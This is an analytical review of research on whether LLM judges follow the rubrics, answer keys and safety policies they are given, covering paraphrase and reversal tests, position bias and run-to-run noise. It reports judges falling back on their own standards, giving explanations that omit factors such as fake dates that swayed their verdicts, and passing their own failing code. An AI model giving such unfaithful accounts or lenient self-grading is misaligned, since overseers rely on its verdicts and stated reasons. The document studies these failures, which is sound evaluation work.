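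Questions a model answers "wrongly" are likely to be ones it's unsure about, and an unsure judge has little reason to resist either key. Some of the disagreements are also slight. One question asks for a word for the separation of church and state. The original key is "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism". The gap may have vanished because these questions rarely provoke resistance with either key.

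A modified explanation, that judges resist keys they find unbelievable, fits the results better. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o accepted the answer that matched the false key 26.8% of the time when the key was random and 71.2% of the time when it was plausible, though both kinds of key contradict the truth. The gap was also larger when the false key named a famous person. A judge can be more certain that Dwayne Johnson didn't play the Elephant Man than that a little-known actor didn't. The gap was smaller for questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge has reason to think its knowledge is out of date.

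Splitting the 1,000 random replacements by whether the judge's own answer had matched the original key could test this further with the existing data. If the gap is large only where the judge knew the answer, the researchers' account is right. If it's equally large on the other 327 questions, an absurd key is enough to cause the failure, even when the judge doesn't know the right answer.

### Stronger and newer judges

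With the flipped AlpacaEval labels, the stronger judge followed the principles better, but size alone doesn't help judges follow answer keys. On NQ-Open with random replacements, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.4 for the 32B version, possibly because a larger model knows more that contradicts a false key.

Reasoning training seems to matter more, at least for the larger Qwen-3 model. Asking for reasoning doesn't have the same effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o to explain its verdict step by step, its gap on the same questions rose from 37.3 to 40.3. In the Mowgli example, the judge writes that the key is incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marks the answer that matches the key as wrong.

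GPT-5's tiny gap might suggest that recent models have outgrown the problem. A test with safety policies is less encouraging. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to classify requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. One of their datasets contains 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, with labels from professional safety annotators. The judges worked under several instructions:

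- no policy at all
- a standard policy, similar to those of the large AI companies
- a mixed policy, under which any mention of self-harm is safe and any mention of sexual content is unsafe
- a strict policy, under which any mention of a sensitive topic is unsafe, even a request for information about where to get help

Removing the standard policy changed accuracy by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the original AlpacaEval labels, this alone could mean that the judges already agreed with the policy or that they ignored it. The altered policies help distinguish the two, because they should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but on average the judges changed about 5%. Even if all of those changes were correct, the judges followed the new policies in no more than a third of the cases where the verdict should have changed. The standard policy was largely redundant for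 these judges, and they largely ignored the altered ones.

Unlike Bagaria and colleagues, Alloula and colleagues can show that weakness isn't the whole explanation. They gave the judges the same policies without mentioning safety and asked them to sort the requests into "class 1" and "class 2". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts, and their accuracy under the altered policies rose. They must have been able to understand and apply much more of those policies than their safety verdicts suggested, but returned to their own standard because they were asked what was safe.

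Weng and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one. Alloula and colleagues accept that some judges can adapt to such a simple change, but point out that the earlier study covered only four judges and that one change of policy.

Alloula and colleagues gave judges an arbitrary policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges made no mistakes on the sports examples. But when the researchers added harmful requests, which this policy counts as safe, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of them wrong. Their developers may have trained them not to label dangerous requests "safe", in which case these errors are closer to refusing the policy than to ignoring it.

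Judges that followed one altered policy well tended to follow the other well too, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. A judge's accuracy under the standard policy did not predict how well it followed either one. Developers who pick the judge that agrees best with human labels therefore learn nothing about whether it will apply their own policy.

The 5% figure is an average over 13 judges, three of which are models fine-tuned for safety classification, and the best general models may do better. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are also from late 2025. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, often failed to handle both sides of a policy change in PolicyShiftGuard. Some of those errors may come from misreading the image, but it still could not be relied on to change its verdict when the policy changed.

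## How is a response to meaning separated from a response to wording?

Changing what a principle means also changes its words. Suppose a developer replaces "choose the more polite answer" with "choose the blunter answer" and some labels change. The judge may be responding to the new meaning, or the new wording may have changed a few close decisions. To tell which, the developer can reword the original principle without changing its meaning, for example as "pick the response that is more polite", and count how many labels change from the rewording alone.

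Many experiments make only one of these edits. Bagaria and colleagues reversed medical criteria but didn't paraphrase them, so nobody knows how many of the changed verdicts would have changed after any rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded instructions but never changed their meaning. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would have got a perfect stability score on their yes-or-no task.

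### Two ways to pass half of the test

A judge that ignores the principle passes every paraphrase test, because its label doesn't depend on how the principle is worded. Another judge might switch its label whenever anything in the prompt changes. It would switch when the experimenter reverses the principle, and with only two labels, the new one is correct whenever the old one was. A test that only reverses principles would therefore rate this judge as a perfect follower. Only a paraphrase would show that it also switches when the meaning stays the same.

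Combining the two edits gives four possible results:

| | Labels stay the same after a paraphrase | Labels change after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels change correctly with the meaning** | The judge follows the principle | The judge uses the principle, but its wording also affects the verdict |
| **Labels don't change correctly with the meaning** | The judge ignores the principle | The judge reacts to the words without applying the principle |

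The bottom row applies only if the new meaning requires different verdicts on the cases tested. If it doesn't, unchanged labels are correct.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They measure how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't change it, and how often it changes after an edit that should. They credit this pair of tests to earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues on ordinary language tasks. They prove that a judge can have any combination of the two rates, so a high score on one implies nothing about the other. Averaging the rates doesn't help either, because a judge that never changes its verdict and a judge that always does both average 50%.

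One experiment edited the text being judged and left the criterion unchanged. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Each judge's pass mark was set so that its verdicts stayed the same after at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of those edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should matter. The pass marks have to be comparable because moving the pass mark of a judge that gives graded scores can improve one of these measures while worsening the other. The results are a good reason not to treat stability as evidence that judges follow principles, though the experiment didn't test whether they do.

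### One criterion, two paraphrases and a reversal

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* (2026), Uyar applies both tests to written criteria, using two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, as judges. Uyar is an independent researcher and self-published the paper.

Each family of cases has one task, two candidate answers and four versions of the criterion: a base version, two paraphrases of it, and a counterfactual version under which the other answer should win. Uyar runs the judge on each version with the answers in both orders and averages the log-probabilities it gives each answer, so a pure preference for one position cancels out.

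One family asks which currency São Tomé and Príncipe uses. The candidates are the dobra, which is correct, and the Eastern Caribbean dollar. The base criterion is an answer key that names the dobra, and the paraphrases express the same key in other words. The counterfactual key names the Eastern Caribbean dollar. Qwen chose the dobra all four times, which counts as follows on the four measures:

- *Base accuracy* is the share of families in which the judge picks the right winner under the base criterion. Qwen does so here.
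- *Group criterion fidelity* is the share of families in which it picks the right winner under all four versions. Qwen fails.
- *Sensitivity* looks only at families where the judge was right under the base criterion, and is the share of those in which it is also right under the counterfactual. Qwen fails.
- *Invariance* looks at the same families, and is the share in which the judge is also right under both paraphrases. Qwen succeeds.

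A researcher who tested only the base key and its paraphrases would have found nothing wrong.

Failures like this were rare with answer keys. Across 600 such families, sensitivity was 98.5% for Qwen and 97.2% for Llama. These results are surprisingly good compared with *Judging Against the Reference*, where GPT-4o, a stronger model, usually rejected answers that matched a false key. A likely reason is that Uyar's judges had to choose between two answers, only one of which matched the key, while GPT-4o graded one answer at a time and could reject both.

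The second set of 600 families is harder. Each family contains two short biographies of the same person, and both are true, so the judge can't choose between them on accuracy. They share an occupation and differ in one other fact, such as an award or a field of work, and the rubric gives more weight to one of those facts. Uyar ran the test with a standard prompt and with one that told the judge more forcefully to follow the criterion.

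| | Qwen, standard | Qwen, strict | Llama, standard | Llama, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 78.3% | 86.3% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| Group criterion fidelity | 49.8% | 67.0% | 21.7% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 74.0% | 84.9% | 42.9% | 39.9% |
| Invariance | 89.6% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 67.6% |
| Choice differs between the two orders | 29.2% | 20.3% | 94.4% | 99.8% |

Uyar emphasises the gap between the first two rows, which is 28.5 points for Qwen and 51.0 for Llama under the standard prompt. Part of that gap arises because it's harder to be right on all four versions than on one. A judge that was right 78.3% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would get all four right in only 37.6% of families, and Qwen did better than that.

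Sensitivity and invariance are more informative. A judge that guessed would score 50% on sensitivity but only 25% on invariance, because invariance requires two correct verdicts. Llama scored 42.9% on sensitivity, so it switched to the right winner less often than a guesser would when the rubric was reversed. It scored 77.5% on invariance, usually keeping its verdict when the rubric was only reworded. Llama therefore seems to make little use of the rubric. Qwen scored 74.0% on sensitivity, so it often did use the rubric.

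As with the reversal pairs of Pitis and colleagues, the share of families in which the judge was right under both the base rubric and its counterfactual gives a minimum for how often the judge follows the rubric. This share was 58% for Qwen (0.783 × 0.740) and 31% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing.

Counting changed verdicts would have missed some of the failures. In one family, one biography of Loretta Graziano Breuning gives her field as happiness and the other gives it as management. Llama chose the wrong biography under the base rubric, then switched to the other under the counterfactual, where that one was wrong. Because its verdict changed when the meaning did, it would have been counted as following the rubric.

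### Stricter prompts and position effects

The strict prompt helped Qwen on the biographies but made Llama worse on every measure in the table. With it, Llama picked whichever biography came first 99.4% of the time, up from 92.2%.

The gap between base accuracy and group fidelity is a poor guide to whether a prompt helps, because it can shrink when base accuracy falls. For Llama on the biographies, the gap shrank from 51.0 points to 44.5 because base accuracy fell more than group fidelity did. On the answer keys, Llama's gap shrank from 2.8 points to 0.5, which Uyar counts as an improvement, but base accuracy fell by two points and group fidelity rose by only 0.3.

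To find out why the judges failed, Uyar audited samples of 50 failed biography families. Under the standard prompt, Uyar attributed 34 of Qwen's failures to position effects and 15 to a failure to apply the criterion. For Llama, the numbers were 36 and 3. Most of the rest were ties, in which the two biographies had equal average scores.

However, the audit favoured this result by counting any family that showed both a position effect and a plain failure as a position effect. Llama's choice depended on the order in at least one version of 599 of the 600 families, so the result was almost inevitable.

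For Qwen, a comparison that doesn't rely on the audit suggests a smaller role for position. Its choice depended on the order at least once in 416 families, and in 31.5% of those it was right under the base rubric but wrong under one of the other three versions. The figure was 21.7% in the 184 families with no position effect. If the first group had failed at this lower rate, there would have been about 41 fewer of these failures across the two groups, out of 171. Position effects therefore seem to explain about a quarter of them, assuming the two groups are otherwise equally hard.

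A position effect is also a form of neglect, because a judge that picks the first answer under any rubric gives verdicts that don't depend on what the rubric requires. The audit matters for deciding what to repair.

### Rewording and relaxing a safety policy

Weng and colleagues applied both tests to judges that decide whether an AI agent behaved safely. Their basic policy lists six grounds for an "unsafe" verdict, such as facilitating fraud or sharing user data without authorisation. A language model reworded this policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning, by restructuring the sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. To test the response to meaning, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient policy that cover the same six risks.

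To allow for run-to-run variation, the researchers ran the original prompt three times and calculated how often two of those runs disagreed. They subtracted this rate from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewording to get the rate of *excess flips*. The table shows this rate for all three kinds of rewording together and for moved exceptions alone. The figures for switching from strict to lenient are not adjusted this way.

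| Judge | Run-to-run changes | Excess flips, all rewordings | Excess flips, moved exceptions | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues report that equivalent rewordings cause up to 9.1% excess flips. That figure is for DeepSeek, and it was 9.5% when they collected the data again later. Their results also include a higher figure, 10.4% for Gemini with restructured sentences, but it fell to 2.1% in the second collection. In one case, an agent had republished material from a public health website, and human annotators labelled this safe under both strict and lenient standards. DeepSeek called it safe in all three runs with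 the original policy, but unsafe when the policy used synonyms or put its exceptions first.

Results like these don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to real changes of meaning and to meaningless rewordings "with comparable strength". Even if we subtract run-to-run changes from the last column as well, switching to the lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as rewording did for Gemini, and about 50 times as many for GPT-5.4-mini. If we count only the kind of rewording that changed the most verdicts for each judge, the ratio is still at least three.

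The claim is better supported for small changes of meaning. Another version of the policy softened phrases such as "must not" to "should avoid". It produced excess flips of 1.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, 4.9% for Claude Haiku, −2.5% for DeepSeek and 6.1% for Gemini, about the same as the equivalent rewordings. But a slightly softer policy may require a different verdict in very few cases, so a small response could be correct. Checking this would require human verdicts under the softer policy, which the study doesn't have.

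A judge's rate of excess flips also depends on the policy, which a single score for each judge would hide. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second basic policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest rate of excess flips among the four smaller judges to the highest, at 6.1%. Claude Haiku's rate dropped to 0.5%.

The four smaller judges also changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts when the researchers added irrelevant notes, such as a version number, to the policy. Some of those changes are ordinary run-to-run variation, but that should change verdicts about equally in both directions, and 35 of the 43 changes went from safe to unsafe. The official-looking notes may have made the policy seem stricter.

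### Do judges overreact to a lenient policy?

Nearly all the verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies went from unsafe to safe. This is the correct direction, but it is weak evidence that a judge applied the policy well. The lenient policy says to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases, and a judge that read only that sentence would also change its verdicts from unsafe to safe. Whether the right cases changed is stronger evidence.

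The cases come from ASSEBench, a benchmark of agent records described in *AgentAuditor* (2025). Humans labeled each record once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. In one example, a user asks how to get around a filter that blocks pirated films. The agent refuses to give links but explains what VPNs do. This response is unsafe under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a case *ambiguous* if its two labels differ and *clear* if they match.

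Their percentages imply that the 200 cases used for the policy switch contained 150 clear cases and 50 ambiguous ones. If the judges had changed their verdicts exactly where the human labels changed, all of them would have changed 25%. Instead, the four judges for which the study reports this breakdown did the following:

| Judge | Clear cases changed | Ambiguous cases changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% |
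| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Every judge changed more verdicts than the human labels justify, and most of the changes were on clear cases. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, changed its verdict on 88 clear cases and 35 ambiguous ones. The judges also kept the same verdict on many ambiguous cases, even though the human labels differ on those cases. Claude Haiku changed its verdict on only 17 of the 50 ambiguous cases, and was barely more likely to do so there than on clear cases.

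But the human labels are a flawed reference for this purpose. According to *AgentAuditor*, the annotators relabelled only the records they had already marked as ambiguous, so every other record automatically kept its original label under both standards.

The judges' policies also differ from the annotators' standards. Under the judges' strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if there is significant harm. Suppose an agent emails a meeting summary to a colleague whom the user mentioned but never named as a recipient. This is unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one, but the annotators might have thought it plainly safe and not reviewed it again. A judge that changed its verdict between the two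 policies would then appear to overreact, even though it applied both correctly.

The judges' verdicts changed more often than the human labels did, but showing that the judges overreacted would require new human verdicts on the clear cases, made under the same two policies the judges read. The evidence does rule out explaining the 32% to 71% by saying that these judges changed their verdicts exactly where people would.

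### What subtracting run-to-run variation can hide

GPT-5.6-sol, the largest and newest judge in the study, does very well on the main measures. It changed 59.0% of its verdicts when the policy became lenient, all in the expected direction, and showed no excess flips under equivalent rewordings. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile" because 31% of its flips were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear cases under an equivalent rewording. The four smaller judges ranged from 18% to 43%.

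That 31% is a share of all the flips, including those that would have happened if the same prompt had been run again. Flips that had nothing to do with the wording could easily produce it. Two-thirds of the ASSEBench cases in this part of the test were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewording counted as equivalent, so if flips were spread evenly over cases and rewordings, 40% of them would count as unreasonable. GPT-5.6-sol's share is below that, so its "Fragile" rating, which comes entirely from the 31%, is very weak evidence of how it responds to wording.

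Its −0.8% doesn't prove that wording has no effect, either. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge says "unsafe" under the original wording and $q$ the probability under the new one. One run under each wording gives different verdicts with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

and two runs under the original wording differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q) - p(1-p)$$

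The first term measures how far the new wording moved the judge. The other two measure whether it made the judge more or less consistent. If the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.7 to 1, the wording has had a large effect, but the result is −0.12 because the judge also became perfectly consistent, which outweighs the shift.

A researcher can remove the extra terms by repeating both wordings and subtracting the average of the two run-to-run flip rates from the flip rate between wordings. That leaves $(p-q)^2$, which agrees with a formula Bellibatlu and colleagues give for their own measure. This value can't be negative, but it is small for an inconsistent judge. A shift from $p = 0.6$ to $q = 0.4$ reverses the judge's usual verdict but produces only 4% excess flips. The same shift would change the label every time for a judge that always gave its more likely verdict.

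Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this with Claude Haiku 4.5. They had it rate the coherence of summaries through a direct connection, then again inside a software system for running agents. In the second set-up, its agreement between repeated runs fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement between two wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between these two figures, which measures the effect of wording, therefore shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had become less reliable in both respects. For this reason, they don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

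The answer format can also change the apparent effect of wording. In the same study, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points on average when judges rated coherence from one to five. When the researchers merged the five scores into "high" and "low", rewording reduced agreement by 7.4 points. A paraphrase control should therefore use the same labels as the meaning-change test it's meant to check.

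### When a paraphrase isn't a paraphrase

All these comparisons assume that the paraphrase has the same meaning as the original. In an early version of their benchmark, Bellibatlu and colleagues included an instruction that reversed what the answers stood for, so a judge that understood both instructions had to give opposite answers. This made every judge look less stable than it was, and the researchers withdrew that version.

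The new version automatically checks that both instructions in each pair require the same set of labels, that neither inverts the question, that both use vocabulary from the right task, and that they aren't near-duplicates. This would catch the earlier mistake, but it can't establish that two instructions require the same judgment. For example, a reader might answer "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" differently for a rounded population figure, calling it factually correct but not accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the implied threshold could shift between wordings, and that no independent person or model scored the pairs for equivalence.

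Weng and colleagues used people. Three annotators compared each original policy with its rewording on six points:

- how strongly it forbids or requires something
- which behaviour it covers
- which exceptions it allows
- who has to justify the action
- what the verdict should be when the facts are uncertain
- how serious a risk must be to count

A rewording passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the language model rewrote the others until they passed.

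The rule is strict, but it depends on the annotators noticing small differences. The same annotators also checked rewordings meant to change the meaning slightly, such as by replacing "must not" with "should avoid". They rated 30% of these as unchanged on all six points. Either the language model often failed to make the change, or the annotators sometimes missed it. It is also unclear how many equivalent rewordings were checked. The paper says that every one used in the main analysis was certified, and three for each of 500 cases would make 1,500, but it describes only 500 annotated pairs.

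The published examples also leave doubt about whether the synonyms preserve meaning. The original clause is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization". In the synonym version, the agent "is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". Authorisation and consent are often the same thing, but a court order can authorise disclosure without the consent of the person concerned. An agent that obeyed the order would comply with the original clause but might violate the new one.

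In the version with the exception at the front, "sharing of private information is acceptable" with verified authorisation. The original clause only forbids unauthorised sharing, and leaves open whether authorised sharing could be wrong for another reason. Other parts of the policy still forbid harm, so the difference may rarely matter. But this kind of rewording had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and some of their changed verdicts could be reasonable responses to a policy that now sounds more permissive. The DeepSeek example isn't one of these, because its verdict became stricter. For restructured sentences and synonyms alone, excess flips were between −1.5% and 3.5% for every judge except Gemini.

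For a test of judges, two wordings of a policy are equivalent if they require the same verdict on every case in the test. Researchers could check this more directly than by comparing the texts. They could have one group of people judge a sample of cases under the original policy and another group judge the same cases under the rewording, then compare the verdicts. The result would hold only for cases like those in the sample. For example, "consent" could be a good paraphrase of "authorization" in a set of cases about email but a bad one in a set that includes court orders.

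## Why does a judge fail to follow a principle, and what helps?

A wrong verdict on a divergent case shows that the judge failed to follow the principle, but not why. In the mortgage question, the principle requires facts without advice, but the judge picks the answer that recommends a fixed rate. The judge may have decided that the principle doesn't apply, perhaps because the user seemed to want help with a choice. It may have taken "advice" to mean only professional advice. It may have agreed that the other answer fits the principle better but given more weight to helpfulness. It may have missed the recommendation in a long answer. Or it may have declined to apply the principle, which is unlikely with mortgages but plausible with a policy that labels dangerous requests as safe.

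Each of these causes has its own check:

| Cause | Check | Result that points to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The judge thinks the principle doesn't apply | Ask about this principle alone, with "not applicable" as an option | It answers "not applicable" |
| It reads a vague principle in line with its default | Replace the vague word with a condition anyone can observe | The verdict becomes correct |
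| It lets other criteria outweigh the principle | Ask which answer the principle favours, then which is better overall | The first answer is right and the second is wrong |
| It can't detect the feature | Ask a factual question, such as "Does this answer recommend a mortgage?" | It gets the fact wrong |
| It declines to apply the principle | Ask for the same sorting with neutral labels | It sorts the cases correctly |

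The factual question should come first, because a judge that can't find the recommendation will probably fail the other checks too. It also needs a separate run, since asking about recommendations may draw the judge's attention to one it had overlooked. Alloula and colleagues used the last check when they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2". Refusals are easy to miss in ordinary data. In the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, for example, the software records "no preference" whenever it can't extract a verdict, so a refusal would look like a tie.

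### Votes on single principles

Clifford and colleagues separate the steps that lead from a list of principles to a verdict. A *discoverer* model proposes principles to explain a set of labelled comparisons. An *annotator* applies one principle at a time to each pair of answers and votes for A, for B, or "not applicable". An *executor* turns the whole list into a single verdict. It can be an ordinary AI judge, which reads all the principles and both answers, or a simple program that counts the annotator's votes.

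They tried this with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, on three sets of human preferences. Each constitution had up to 30 principles. With the same principles, the AI judge's answer matched the majority vote on only 73.4% of test pairs.

This looks like a judge that understands each principle but lets something else decide. However, some of the gap comes from how the votes are counted. On average, a principle in these constitutions applied to about 14% of the training pairs, so a list of 30 produced only about four votes per pair. The program picks answer A when the votes are tied, so on those pairs it agrees with the judge only by luck. Following the majority vote also isn't the same as following the constitution, because nothing in the constitution makes every principle count equally.

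The judge matched the human labels slightly more often than the majority vote did, at 64.5% against 60.7%. The judge's default preferences could easily account for the difference, since GPT-4o matched most of the AlpacaEval labels with no constitution at all. The higher score therefore doesn't mean the judge made better use of the principles. Clifford and colleagues similarly conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's own unstated policy.

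The single votes were unreliable too. Two different models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the same model run twice. When both judged that it applied, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs. Much of the 82.8% agreement could arise by chance, since two models that each marked a random 14% of pairs as relevant would agree on 76% of them.

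Much of the disagreement about which answer a principle favours comes from the smaller models. DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with each other on 78% to 80% of votes, close to the average rate at which a model agrees with itself. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the other five on only about 66%. So a wrong vote from a small judge may be noise, and a researcher should repeat the vote before concluding that the judge misread the principle.

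### Do judges reweight the criteria?

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges for an overall preference and for separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. They averaged the results over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the language models being judged, the style score correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

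These correlations can't show that style decided the verdicts, because they compare whole models, and a model with good style is often more accurate as well. In a more direct second experiment, the researchers altered every answer from one model in a particular way and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

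A judge that gives more weight to tone than to truth would produce that result, but so would one that didn't detect the false fact. The correctness scores for the altered answers could distinguish the two. If they fell sharply while the overall score barely moved, the judge detected the error but gave other criteria more weight. The alterations also differ in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the error affects one.

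A year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how much of the overall verdict the five criterion scores explain. They fitted a regression

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall score in comparison $i$ and $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$. The share of variation in $o_i$ that the criteria left unexplained ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's share fell to 71%. Adding squares and products of the scores explained only about three points more.

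The unexplained part may reflect something other than disobedience. The judge was prompted to consider how much each criterion should count in the question's domain, but the regression uses one set of weights for every question. A judge that gave correctness more weight for code and style more weight for poetry would be following its instructions, but the regression would leave some of that variation unexplained. Verdicts that the software couldn't read and recorded as ties would also weaken the fit.

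Criterion scores can also explain a verdict very well even if the judge never considered the criteria separately. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had correlations above 0.93, so a judge may have formed a single impression of each answer and based all six scores on it. An experimenter could test this by changing one feature of an answer, such as its length, and checking whether only the matching score changes.

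### Vague criteria and missed features

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives an example of the effect of a vague word, in this case "correct." Three judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings hardly distinguished explanations whose advice would work from the rest. The AUROC, the probability that an explanation with working advice gets a higher rating than one without it, was 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

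The same prompt also asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request allowed. One judge, Luna, reached 0.96 on that question. It could evidently detect the feature, but the word "correct" didn't prompt it to check for it. Luna may not have misread anything, because a reason can be true but useless as advice. But a developer who writes "correct" but means "would work" will get a judge that approves nearly everything.

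Precise wording doesn't help when the judge can't detect the feature. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges check instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". The judges were right 81% to 91% of the time, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 84% and GPT-5 at 91%. They saw one instruction at a time, so no other criterion could outweigh it, and "no commas" leaves little to interpret. Even these scores may overstate the judges' ability, because a judge that approved everything would also score well if most of the answers obeyed the instructions.

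Judges can be especially bad at finding faults in their own work. On a programming benchmark, GPT-5 judged 97% of test results correctly. But it was 20 times as likely to pass failing code it had written itself as failing code from unrelated models. One possible reason is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code also misunderstands it when judging that code. A detection check should therefore use answers from several models.

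A judge can also reach the correct verdict without detecting that an answer breaks a principle. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for advertisements with a "count limit 100". OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both pick the answer that human experts preferred. o3 detects that the other answer is over the limit, but o3-mini counts the heading "Under 100 Characters" in the winner's favor without checking whether it is true. If the answer that was too long had carried that heading instead, o3-mini might well have chosen it.

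### Do written reasons show that the judge used the principle?

It's tempting to look for the principle in the judge's explanation. But a judge that has just read "choose the more polite answer" will probably write about politeness whatever its verdict rests on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge mentions politeness in 95% of its explanations when it uses the principle and in 80% when it ignores it. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a mention raises the probability that the judge used the principle from 50% to

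$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%$$

Several experiments have tested the opposite error, in which an explanation leaves out something that did affect the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) took 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts, falsely dated one item in each pair 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapped the dates. On the factual pairs, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points toward the "new" answer, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. On the creative pairs, it moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and again no explanation mentioned the date. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported the same omission.

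On the factual pairs, two of the six judges mentioned the date more often: Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%. On the creative pairs, these rates fell to 0% and 5%, although the date still moved their choices by about 30 points. All six models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may mention such influences more often. For these judges, an explanation that mentions only the principle is no evidence that the principle alone decided the verdict.

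*Faithful or Fabricated?* reports that when misleading labels on the answers left the verdict unchanged, the explanations of five small open judges still changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are hard to believe as average distances. By the paper's formula, 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5 between the numerical representations of the two explanations, so they would point in largely opposite directions even though both explanations discuss the same two summaries. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the figures may be that share instead. Either way, the wording of these explanations depended on more than the reasons for the verdict.

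Other studies test whether judges' reasons are good. Wang, Liu and colleagues broke expert explanations into points and counted how many appeared in a judge's own list of five reasons. The best of the 19 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, listed only about 40% of the points. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro supported 26% of its correct verdicts with flawed critiques, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%.

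Both studies treat one human explanation as the standard, but two experts might give different good reasons for the same choice. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without comparing experts' explanations with each other. Even if a judge gives a sound reason, that reason may not have produced its verdict. To show that politeness mattered, a researcher has to change the principle or the politeness of an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

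Written reasons are more useful for diagnosing a wrong verdict. If a judge writes that the rule doesn't apply, or that the answer key is mistaken (as in the Mowgli example), the researcher knows which check to try first.

### Clearer principles

Clifford and colleagues refined their principles automatically. Their procedure tests each candidate on a small sample and drops those that rarely apply or predict the human choices badly. The discoverer then rewrites borderline candidates after seeing some of their successes and failures. The unrefined principles include "uses more specific and professional language", while refined ones tend to have exceptions, such as a preference for complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy".

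Agreement between the AI judge and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. But different models hardly agreed more about which answer a refined principle favoured (73.0%, up from 72.2%), and they agreed slightly less about whether it applied (80.9%, down from 82.8%), so the rewriting doesn't seem to have made the principles much clearer to them. The refined principles applied to more pairs, which probably meant fewer tied votes. The procedure also keeps principles that predict human choices, and a judge is likely to agree with those principles already. That would raise agreement even if the judge got no better at following a principle.

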